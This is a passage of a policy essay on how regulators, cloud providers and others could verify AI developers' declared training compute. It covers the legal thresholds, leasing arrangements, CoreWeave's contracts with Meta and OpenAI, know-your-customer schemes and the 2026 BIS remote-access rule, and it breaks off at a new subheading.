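# Verifying declared training compute in leased and self-built GPU clusters

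## Declared training compute and what checking it means

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and the largest models take well over 10^25 of them. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use this total to decide which developers must report on the risks of their models. In practice, developers supply the number themselves. To check it, a regulator has to find out what ran on tens of thousands of chips, which may belong to the developer or be rented from a cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies can help with the check because they are intermediaries between developers and regulators and already keep records for billing.

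A language model consists of a large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, the developer's software feeds it text as tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A single chip would take too long to process trillions of tokens, so developers spread the work across a cluster of thousands of specialised chips linked by a fast network. As Erben, Negele and colleagues note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and in July 2024 xAI's site in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000. A large training run usually lasts two to four months.

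### Estimating the number

Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter for every token, which gives the standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula omits some computation, mainly the extra work that very long texts require, but it is still fairly accurate. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06×10^25 that Erben and colleagues report from a more detailed count. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

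Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, using 50,000 H100s for 100 days. The estimated training compute is 6 × (5×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 9×10^25 FLOP, just under the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use. If the developer really used 33.5 trillion tokens, the true total is 1.005×10^26 FLOP, and understating the token count by little more than a tenth has hidden that the model is over the threshold. At the same pace, the undeclared operations would take about twelve more days on the same cluster.

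An outsider cannot simply redo this calculation, because developers often treat the parameter count and the size of the training data as trade secrets. A second method estimates compute from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Erben and colleagues recommend it to regulators partly because it reveals less about the model.

### Why laws use it, and where they draw the line

Training compute appeals to lawmakers for several reasons. More compute has generally meant a more capable model. Developers can estimate it before training starts and know it before release. It is expensive, so a high threshold exempts small firms. And outsiders can supposedly verify it without seeing the model itself. Critics such as Sara Hooker object that small models often beat larger ones and that nobody has justified the particular thresholds scientifically. Erben and colleagues concede much of this, including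 that the link between compute and capability has weakened as developers put more effort into the stages after the main training run. They still consider compute the best proxy available before a model's release. The current rules do little to settle whether outsiders can verify it.

The EU AI Act sets the lowest of the current risk thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers have been liable to fines for breaking these duties since 2 August 2026. The run of 9×10^25 FLOP is nine times the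 EU threshold, so a tenth more or less would still leave it well above.

In the United States the threshold is ten times higher. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the law firm Alston & Bird reports. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the law firm Davis Polk reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the heavier duties for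 "large" developers now depend on annual revenue above $500 million, whereas they previously depended on compute. The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also set a federal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second. (An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15, so a cluster of 50,000 would have fallen below the cluster threshold.) President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Much of the research on verification dates from before then, and Heim and colleagues built their main case study on the order, so the federal duties described in that literature no longer apply.

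SB 53 has a compute threshold, but the report it requires developers to publish on each frontier model doesn't have to include a compute figure. Often a developer declares compute only by implication. Publishing no such report on a new model implies that the model stayed under 10^26, and nobody receives a number to check. The legislature seems to have seen the problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

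The rules also differ in what they count. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The European Commission also counts the compute used to generate training data with another model, including data the developer discarded, unless the data are publicly accessible. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models. A developer could therefore truthfully declare two different totals for one model, and its chips will have performed more operations than either total. A verifier has to know which rule a declaration follows before calling it false.

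A declared figure can also be wrong through honest error. The European Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. For a declared 9×10^25, the range is 6.3×10^25 to 1.17×10^26. All of that range is above a threshold of 10^25, but it falls on both sides of 10^26, so a threshold of 10^26 would be impossible to apply to this run with the same tolerance. California's definition of a frontier model specifies no margin of error or method of estimation.

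### Three claims to check

"Verifying training compute" can mean several things. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the clearest breakdown in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper about agreements between states that do not trust each other. They start from two goals: to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, and to confirm that there are no undeclared uses. Each goal has two subgoals. Subgoal 1B concerns the content of the rules, for example whether a declared model passes a test for dangerous capabilities. The other three concern quantities of compute and apply equally to a domestic regulator.

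| Claim | Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | How it could be false in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The declared run used the stated amount | 1A | The run took 1.005×10^26 FLOP, not 9×10^25 |
| No large undeclared run took place on known chips | 2A | The same 50,000 chips also trained a second model, which the developer never mentioned |
| No large cluster is unknown | 2B | The developer has another 50,000 chips at a site that no regulator knows about |

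Evidence for one of these claims may be worthless for the others. A perfect log of the declared run cannot rule out a second run a month later, and a complete record of the known cluster's activity cannot rule out a second cluster. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer that wants to cheat will pick whichever subgoal is easiest to get around, so a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. They also note that small violations can add up, such as a little unaccounted time on a known cluster and a little more on a hidden one.

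Their paper deals with "large-scale" use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for multiple months. The missing tenth in the example equals roughly 6,000 chips for 100 days, near the bottom of that range. They also warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not reliably distinguish small violations from statistical noise. A scheme that would reliably expose an entire secret training programme might therefore still miss a modest discrepancy that determines whether a model exceeds a statutory threshold.

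### Who does the checking

What counts as sufficient evidence depends a great deal on who is asking.

A cloud provider knows from its own billing records how many chips a customer had and for how long. It normally does not know the parameter count or the number of tokens. Erben and colleagues note that the provider's data yield only an upper bound on the size of a training run, since the customer may also have used the chips for other things. This bound is still useful for checking whether a developer has understated its compute, provided the developer used no other chips. If the bound is below 10^26, the training run was too, but if it is above, the provider has to learn more about what the chips were doing.

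Regulators can work largely from documents if they can demand them and punish false ones. The EU AI Act already requires developers to record a model's training compute, training time and energy consumption and to hand over the records on request. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for two estimates of training compute, one from parameters and one from hardware, and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This would be inexpensive and could start now, but I would not expect it to catch the developer in the example. The two methods can differ by up to a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses, and the developer supplies both sets of inputs, so false figures would pass if they were consistent with each other.

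A private auditor has closer access to the evidence, but the client sets the terms of that access. The auditor would want to check the developer's training logs against records the developer did not produce, such as invoices from a chip vendor or cloud company. The contract and any audit law that applies determine who can read the findings.

A rival state would accept very little of this. It has to assume that the developer, the cloud company and the host government might all be colluding to deceive it, so it could place almost no reliance on their records. Baker and colleagues consider what might satisfy such a verifier: security features inside the chips, monitoring devices that both sides have inspected, staff interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. They judge that the technical options still need substantial research before they could withstand a determined state's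 efforts to evade them. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, though their effectiveness is unclear.

The public has the least evidence, since it can only read what developers choose to publish and test released models. Because performance tends to rise predictably with compute, Erben and colleagues propose estimating from benchmark scores how much compute a model probably needed, and investigating models that perform suspiciously well for their declared total. This might expose a gross understatement, but not an understatement of a tenth, because better data or a more efficient algorithm could easily account for a difference that small.

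### Why the worry is usually understatement

Under all of these laws, duties begin above a compute threshold, and nothing rewards a developer for reporting a higher number. Erben and colleagues therefore worry that developers will report too little compute or fail to report a large run at all. The temptation to underreport is strongest close to a threshold. Understating the example run's compute by a tenth would take the model out of California's definition of a frontier model and remove the duty to publish a transparency report on it. To escape the European presumption, the same developer would have to understate its compute about tenfold, which is much harder to make plausible.

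A developer can also overstate the compute used in one run to hide another. Suppose a verifier knows about the 50,000 chips and requires the developer to account for all 100 days. If the developer secretly spent 20 of those days on a second model, it could include that compute in the figure it declares for the first run, and the total would still match. A verifier who wants to detect undeclared runs therefore has to check whether the declared figure is too high as well as whether it is too low.

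## Who controls what in leased and self-built clusters

To check whether a declared figure is too high or too low, a verifier needs records from someone other than the developer. How many such records exist depends on how the developer got its chips. A developer may rent chips by the hour, own everything, or use one of several arrangements in between. In each case, verification depends on who owns the chips, who controls the lowest layer of software on the machines, who can read the power meters and network switches, and who invoices the developer.

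In an ordinary cloud, the provider often runs a hypervisor, a program beneath the customer's operating system that divides the machines among customers and can also show the provider how heavily each machine is used. If the developer controls this lowest layer instead, the provider can no longer see this usage from inside the machines. Power meters and network switches sit outside the machines. A switch passes data between machines and counts the traffic, and whoever runs the switch can read the count without relying on the machines' software.

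### From hourly rental to full ownership

On-demand cloud is the simplest form of leasing. The provider typically charges for each hour a customer holds a GPU, and charges separately for storage and network use (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*). Some providers meter by the second. The bill therefore shows fairly closely which machines the customer held and when.

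A developer that needs 50,000 linked chips for 100 days will normally reserve them. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, had 43 data centres at the end of 2025. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, most of its customers sign multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts, under which they pay for the agreed capacity whether or not they use it. The contracts last about five years on average. In the example, a take-or-pay customer would reserve 120 million chip-hours and owe the same amount even if the chips sat idle for two weeks. The invoice is therefore good evidence of how much capacity the developer held, but not of how much it used.

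In a bare-metal lease, the provider owns, houses and repairs the machines, but the developer installs its own operating system with no provider software beneath it. This gives the developer more control over performance and secrecy, and leaves the provider with its invoices and whatever it can measure from outside the machines.

Some providers build or fit out an entire site for one developer. This helps a verifier in one respect, because the main power meter records only that developer's demand, whereas at a shared site someone has to divide the reading among many customers.

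In colocation, the developer buys the chips and rents the building, power and cooling. The building's operator bills for space and electricity and has no commercial need to know what the machines are doing. American export controls may be changing this. A law firm's advisory on Mondaq (2026) warns that the controls apply to the chips themselves, so a data centre operator may be liable for restricted chips or sanctioned users in its building, even if they came in through a subtenant. Operators that only hosted other firms' servers could once assume that these rules were not a serious concern for them. The advisory tells them to be ready to show which GPUs they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purposes. An operator that follows this advice will have roughly the same customer information as a cloud provider, but still no record of chip-hours.

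A financing vehicle is a company set up to buy the chips, usually with borrowed money, and lease them to the developer. If the developer runs the site itself, the financing vehicle may have no engineers there and receive no readings from the machines. Its records will mainly cover purchases, loans and rent. These can help establish how many chips exist, but they contain little about what the developer ran on them.

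Cloud providers also borrow against their chips, so the legal owner and the operator can be different companies even in an ordinary lease. CoreWeave pays for most of its infrastructure with debt tied to particular assets and backed by take-or-pay contracts. Its contract with Meta includes terms for transferring an order to a CoreWeave affiliate for financing, and Meta cannot reasonably refuse if the affiliate passes Meta's supplier checks. For verification, knowing who operates a cluster is more useful than knowing who owns it. A verifier who traced title to the chips in such an order might find a company with no operating records, while CoreWeave's engineers held all the relevant information.

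In a fully self-built cluster, the developer owns and runs both the chips and the site. Heim and colleagues treat such a developer as its own compute provider, so that it cannot escape a provider's duties by calling its use of the chips internal. They acknowledge that developer and provider are then essentially the same entity, which removes the check an independent provider could supply. As substitutes, they suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections, or supervision like that of corporations that run their own banks.

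| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who controls the lowest software layer | Who reads the power meter and network switches | Who invoices the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-demand cloud | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, for chip-hours |
| Reserved cluster | Provider | Usually the provider | Provider | Provider, for capacity held |
| Bare-metal lease | Provider | Developer | Usually the provider, within limits set by contract | Provider, for capacity held |
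| Site built for one tenant | Provider | Either, depending on the contract | Provider; the site's meter covers one customer | Provider, for the site's capacity |
| Colocation | Developer | Developer | Building operator reads the meter, developer reads the switches | Building operator, for space and power; chip vendor, for the sale |
| Financing vehicle with leaseback | Vehicle | Developer | Developer or its contractor | Vehicle, for rent |
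| Fully owned cluster | Developer | Developer | Developer; a utility may also meter the site's supply | Chip vendor, for the sale; utility, for power |

These are typical allocations, and the parties to a deal can agree on different ones. The entries for single-tenant sites, colocation and leasebacks are the least certain because they are based on the general structure of such deals rather than on published contracts.

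### Five kinds of data

Even where a separate provider exists, it doesn't see everything. Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and spoke to people in the industry. They sorted the available data into five categories and judged how easily a customer could falsify or disguise each. The last column below applies their categories to a bare-metal lease.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer distort it? | Does it survive a bare-metal lease? |
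| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it | Yes |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours held | Yes | Hardly or not at all | Yes |
| Cluster-level readings | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance | Physically yes, but the contract may restrict it |
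| Node-level readings | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance | Mostly no, unless the customer shares it |
| Code and data | Training software, datasets, model settings | No | Not applicable, since providers don't hold it | No, but providers did not have it before |

Billing records are the most reliable of the five because the provider owns the chips and wants payment for all of them. A customer can give a false name or disguise its workload, but it cannot easily persuade a provider that it rented 40,000 chips when it rented 50,000.

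In a bare-metal lease, the provider mainly loses access to node-level readings. (A node is a single computer in the cluster, usually containing several AI chips.) Counting the operations on a chip, or measuring how fast data moves in and out of its memory, generally requires privileged software on the machine, and here the developer controls that software. The developer can still choose to share the readings. CoreWeave, for example, sells a system called Mission Control that lets both the company and its customers schedule work and monitor performance. If a developer ran such a system on a bare-metal cluster, the provider might keep a good view of the cluster, though the developer could presumably withdraw that access.

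The provider can take cluster-level readings without privileged access. Heim and colleagues name two: the power each machine draws, and the timing, volume and destination of data passing between machines. A machine draws much more power when it is working than when it is idle, and traffic between two machines suggests that they are working on the same job. In a bare-metal lease, these readings are the provider's main evidence of what a customer did with its chips, beyond the fact that it held them, so the terms on which the provider may collect and keep the readings matter a great deal.

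Under almost any lease, the provider normally won't look at the customer's code or data without permission unless it has to keep the cluster working or the law compels it. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually give providers some of the information they lack. Many recent chips, including the H100, can run software in a sealed area and produce a signed statement about it, so a customer might prove one fact about a training run without revealing the rest. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

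### What providers may look at

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often collect cluster-level and node-level data to understand customers' workloads and improve their own services. Whether a provider may do this for a particular customer depends on the contract. CoreWeave's securities filings include two contracts that can be compared. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, covers ordinary cloud services, and its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare metal. The published versions are redacted and omit the exhibits, including the acceptable use policies. Both contracts come from one provider, and larger cloud companies may negotiate differently.

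The Meta and OpenAI contracts differ most sharply over monitoring. Under the Meta contract, CoreWeave may monitor how Meta uses the service, compile statistics and metadata about that use, and use them for any internal business purpose as long as they do not identify Meta. Under the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave may compile statistics about the operation of the service only if they relate to its own performance, such as uptime, error rates, "capacity utilization" and the monitoring of security events. These statistics must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's confidential information.

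The main text of OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave doesn't define "capacity utilization", which might mean the share of machines in working order or how heavily OpenAI was using them. Confidential information includes anything CoreWeave learns by observation that it should reasonably understand to be confidential. A power log that revealed the start and length of an unannounced training run could well be confidential under that definition. CoreWeave presumably has to measure power and network traffic to keep the site running. But a verifier would want it to keep those measurements, link them to the customer and analyse them for signs of training, and the contract gives CoreWeave little freedom to do so on its own initiative.

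Both contracts strictly limit CoreWeave's access to customer data. CoreWeave may look at what Meta stores or creates on its machines only as far as necessary to provide the service or comply with the law. It may look at OpenAI's data only to comply with the law or a binding demand from an authority, and it must first notify OpenAI and help it seek a protective order. Under both contracts, CoreWeave has no obligation to assess the customer's data for material subject to particular legal requirements. Under OpenAI's, it also has no right to do so ("no obligation (or right)").

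Providers keep little of this data after the lease ends. Subject to the law, CoreWeave must apply a "zero retention" policy to OpenAI's data and delete Meta's on request after a recovery period. A year after the example run, a verifier would probably find that the provider still had invoices and perhaps some service statistics, but no copy of the training logs.

CoreWeave cannot freely share even its invoices. Both contracts treat the order forms, which set out how much capacity the customer is buying, as confidential, and the OpenAI contract also keeps the agreement's existence confidential. CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to include the terms in a securities filing, though OpenAI could not unreasonably withhold it. Both contracts allow disclosure when the law compels it, so a regulator with the right powers could obtain the records, but a journalist or private auditor would need the customer's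 consent.

### Permitted use, subleasing and audits

CoreWeave provides machines to OpenAI for the business operations of OpenAI and its affiliates, including the services they sell. Neither contract requires the customer, in its main text, to report whether it is training a model, how large the model is, or when a run begins and ends. CoreWeave has no commercial reason to ask. In its annual report, it advertises that customers can switch capacity between training and inference (running a finished model) as their needs change.

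CoreWeave has more freedom to act on a suspected violation under its contract with Meta than under its contract with OpenAI. It can terminate Meta's contract for a serious breach that Meta fails to correct, and misuse of the service counts as a breach. It can also suspend Meta's access at its own discretion to protect its network. It can suspend OpenAI's service only in listed circumstances, such as a legal order, a binding demand from an agency that oversees CoreWeave, agreed maintenance or non-payment. If OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully or breaks the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave can claim compensation but cannot end the contract on that ground. Heim and colleagues hoped that providers might enforce safety rules through their terms of service, but CoreWeave has given up much of its power to do so with OpenAI, one of its largest customers.

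If a customer obeys a contract's limits on subleasing, the company that pays for a cluster also controls it, so a verifier has more reason to trust the name on the invoice. Meta may not rent, lease or transfer the service without CoreWeave's written approval. OpenAI may not rent out or resell the machines unless both sides agree. CoreWeave's standard terms for its ARENA service similarly bar customers from giving any third party access.

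This has two weaknesses. First, CoreWeave would struggle to detect a breach on bare metal, because it cannot see who logs in to the customer's operating system. Second, the restriction on OpenAI does not cover the "Customer Environment", meaning whatever OpenAI sets up on the machines. OpenAI needs that exception to serve its own users, but it also appears to allow OpenAI to offer an outside company a training service that runs on CoreWeave's chips, and the invoice would then show only OpenAI's name.

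Neither contract's main text gives CoreWeave a right to audit what the customer does with the chips or provides for an outside inspector. The inspection rights that do appear belong to the customer. OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems for security weaknesses and ask about its security standards. The Meta contract lets each side show confidential information to its own auditors if they need to see it, but this does not give a verifier access. The omitted exhibits might contain further audit terms, but based on the published text, a verifier would need legal powers or a new agreement with the developer.

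The later of these two contracts is also more restrictive and makes leasing less transparent, although two contracts prove little about the market. It covers the kind of cluster on which a leading developer trains its largest models. Such a customer is valuable enough to negotiate its own terms and has more secrets to protect than most. The standard terms that small customers accept online may therefore overstate what a provider can learn about the few customers that matter to regulators.

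### Where the main developers stand

Most large developers combine several of these arrangements, and a single contract can change a developer's position. Carpinelli and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did not own large data centres and met their computing needs by buying cloud services.

OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer that leases bare-metal servers. In September 2025, CoreWeave announced that it would power the training of OpenAI's "most advanced next-generation models", under contracts then worth up to $22.4 billion in total (CoreWeave, 2025). OpenAI also has a long-standing cloud partnership with Microsoft, which is one of its investors. At least two companies therefore hold records of the chips OpenAI uses.

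Anthropic spreads its leases across more providers. Carpinelli and colleagues describe Amazon as its primary cloud provider, and both Amazon and Google are investors and partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reports a multi-year agreement with CoreWeave, announced in April, for Nvidia chips in American data centres. CoreWeave said the capacity would help Anthropic build and deploy its Claude models, so the lease alone does not show how much of the capacity is used for training. The companies have not published the terms, so it is unclear whether CoreWeave sees more of Anthropic's activity than it does of OpenAI's.

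Google develops its Gemini models in-house and operates one of the three largest clouds, so it is both developer and provider. It can therefore be the independent second party for Anthropic's training runs, but not for its own. Google also designs its own AI chips with the chip company Broadcom, so a verifier who counted only Nvidia's sales would miss part of its capacity.

Meta is closer to Google than to OpenAI. Its data centres are about as extensive as those of the big cloud companies, but they mainly serve its own applications. Meta also rents chips from CoreWeave, which therefore holds records of them. Only Meta holds the operating records of the rest of its chips.

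xAI is the hardest of the five to place. Its huge Memphis site is an obvious candidate for a self-built cluster. The size of a site does not establish who holds title to the chips in it, however, and a developer can run a cluster entirely by itself while a financing vehicle owns the hardware. For a verifier the difference is small, since in both cases xAI's own staff would hold the operating records.

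A mixture of this kind weakens any single provider's evidence. Suppose the developer in the example rented 25,000 of its chips and owned the other 25,000. The provider's invoices would cover 60 million of the 120 million chip-hours. Even if accurate, they could be consistent with a training run of almost any size, because they would contain nothing about the owned chips.

### The argument for leasing in six premises

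Outsiders might be able to verify more about leased clusters than self-built ones, because the developer rents the chips from a second party that has its own records. But this holds only if six things are true.

1. **A separate party exists.** Someone other than the developer operates the chips or at least keeps independent records of them. A financing vehicle that only collects rent meets this condition in law but hardly in practice.
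2. **It knows who the user is.** The provider can link the account to the organisation that actually directs the work, even if that organisation acts through an affiliate, a reseller or another customer.
3. **Its records bound the compute.** From the number of chips, their type and the hours held, the provider can calculate a maximum that the customer's training run cannot have exceeded on those chips.
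4. **It can tell training apart.** The provider can distinguish a large training run from inference, from many small experiments and from idle time, using only the readings that the software arrangement and the contract leave it.
5. **Someone can add up the whole.** If the developer uses several providers, or rents some chips and owns others, some party can combine the records without missing a cluster or counting one twice.
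6. **It is independent and free to speak.** The provider has no strong reason to protect the developer, and neither contract nor law prevents it from giving the verifier what it knows.

A verifier does not always need all six. The fourth is unnecessary if the upper bound for all clusters combined is below the threshold, though that bound could easily exceed 10^26 for 50,000 chips held for 100 days. A regulator that can compel disclosure does not need the provider to be willing, as long as the provider keeps honest records. Every verifier needs the fifth, because a provider's records leave out any chips held elsewhere.

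## Identifying the user of the chips

A provider's invoice helps a verifier only if it names the organisation that directs the work. A developer could rent through an affiliate, a reseller or a shell company (one with no business of its own, set up to hide an owner), and the record of 50,000 chips for 100 days would then name the wrong organisation. Banks have the same problem with accounts, and governments require them to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it.

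*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes giving firms that rent out AI chips duties similar to those of American banks. Banks must identify each business customer and its "beneficial owners", the people who control it or own at least 25% of it. They must also look harder at risky customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed three changes to the collection of beneficial-owner information, including one to how often banks must collect it, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

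### Egan and Heim's scheme

The checks would apply only above a threshold of total computation. Egan and Heim suggest starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023, and revising it as training becomes more efficient or society gets better at handling the risks. The provider would keep a running total for each customer from the chip-hours it already counts for billing. Warnings might go off at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

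Egan and Heim expect that a provider will usually know when it signs the contract that a customer will cross the threshold. Orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars, and customers have to request scarce chips in advance and negotiate with sales staff.

The provider would collect the customer company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and lists of directors and board members. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it would collect names and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. It would then check these details against government registries at home and abroad. Most companies have the information ready because their banks ask for it too. The customer would also describe in general terms what it wants the chips for, and the provider would look into anyone the customer sublets them to.

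The provider would then watch for changes, such as a much larger order or a pattern of use that does not fit the stated purpose. It would record each decision to grant or refuse compute above the threshold. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched an official "high-risk" profile. Possible signs of high risk include a place on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong links to a country of concern, funding of unclear origin, or a request for far more compute than the current leading models need.

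An established American developer would probably pass these checks without any report to the government, and its file would stay with the provider. To verify the declared 9×10^25 FLOP, a regulator would need to know which provider to ask and have the power to ask it.

A customer might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its order, a practice banks call "structuring". American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers broke large sums into smaller ones, until lawmakers made this a crime. A compute provider's fraud staff can look for several accounts that belong to the same customer. To catch a customer that spreads its orders across providers, the providers have to compare customer lists, which antitrust law may restrict because they are competitors. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what is allowed, or Congress to protect such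 sharing by statute. They also point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

The reliability of this kind of matching depends on how well providers check their customers' identities. If a developer rents from one provider through a shell company in Delaware and from another through one in Singapore, the lists will match only if both providers have discovered the common owner.

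If everything works in the running example, the provider's file will contain the developer's legal name, its owners, an order for 50,000 H100s for 100 days, and a stated purpose. The file establishes who had access to how much computing capacity, but not whether the developer trained a model, how many models it trained, or how many operations each took. Egan and Heim concede that a provider can hardly verify the stated purpose, since both training and inference need large numbers of chips. Even for a customer that only develops models, they estimate total use at two to four times the compute of the training itself, because developers also experiment and refine along the way.

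The banking precedent also suggests some caution about the quality of KYC files. For more than a decade after the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules took effect in 1972, regulators did not enforce them and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Egan and Heim therefore recommend real fines for deliberate violations, along with rewards for whistleblowers. A verifier given a provider's KYC file would want to know whether anyone had ever checked such files.

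### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The United States came close to imposing a general duty of this kind. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify and record who opens accounts with them, to combat malicious cyber activity. Three years later the Department published a draft rule covering American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented servers, storage and networks) and their foreign resellers. A law firm's summary reproduced on Longterm Wiki lists duties of diligence, reporting and record-keeping, including a "Customer Identification" programme.

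The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* also covers dangerous AI models, which it describes by what they might do, such as help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. A cloud provider would struggle to apply this description. It can see how many chips a customer has, but even the developer is uncertain what a model still in training will be able to do.

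It is unclear whether the Department still intends to complete this rule, and a verifier should not treat it as binding. Even if completed, it would do little to document chip leases by American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose declarations California and New York will want to check, because it was aimed at foreign customers.

### The rule in force since November 2026

The current federal rule came out of export controls. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to those controls. It confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim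 Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reversed course. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. That purpose does not include checking declared training compute, though some of the new records could be useful for it.

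The central provision, section 744.24, applies to anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips or transfers them within a foreign country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), they need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries are China, Russia, Iran and about twenty others.

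Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's computing power as its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16). Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. According to National Law Review, 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are enough to exceed an aggregate TPP of 12 million.

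To see what 12 million TPP of H100s can do, divide by the bit length and multiply by time and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. At 40% utilisation for a year:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5×10^17 FLOP per second

7.5×10^17 × 3.15×10^7 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 9.5×10^24 FLOP

A customer just below the trigger could therefore come close to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a year of 16-bit training, but would need more than ten years to reach California's 10^26. An H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the same customer could perform about 1.9×10^25 FLOP in a year if it were able to train entirely at that precision. The 50,000 chips in the running example total about 792 million TPP, or about 66 times the trigger.

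Egan and Heim's threshold is based on accumulated operations, whereas TPP measures only capacity. A customer with 800 H100s for one week has access to the same aggregate TPP as a customer with 800 for three years. A record kept for this rule may therefore show how large a customer's cluster was but not how long the customer had it, which a verifier needs to know to estimate training compute.

#### Linked data centres

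An operator cannot stay below 12 million TPP by dividing the chips among linked sites. The rule adds together the TPP of "linked data centers", whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The link can be physical or digital. For example, four linked sites that each offer the same Chinese company 200 H100s provide about 12.7 million TPP in total, so the licence requirement applies.

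Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule does not clearly resolve whether an operator should combine the TPP available to separate customers. For example, if two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s, each has access to 7.9 million TPP, and together they have 15.8 million. The firm expects that companies will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. If foreign operators keep these records to satisfy BIS, a regulator interested in training compute could use them to see how many chips each customer had access to. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing they sell to restricted companies separate from the rest, which would make those customers easier to account for.

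#### The customer's customer

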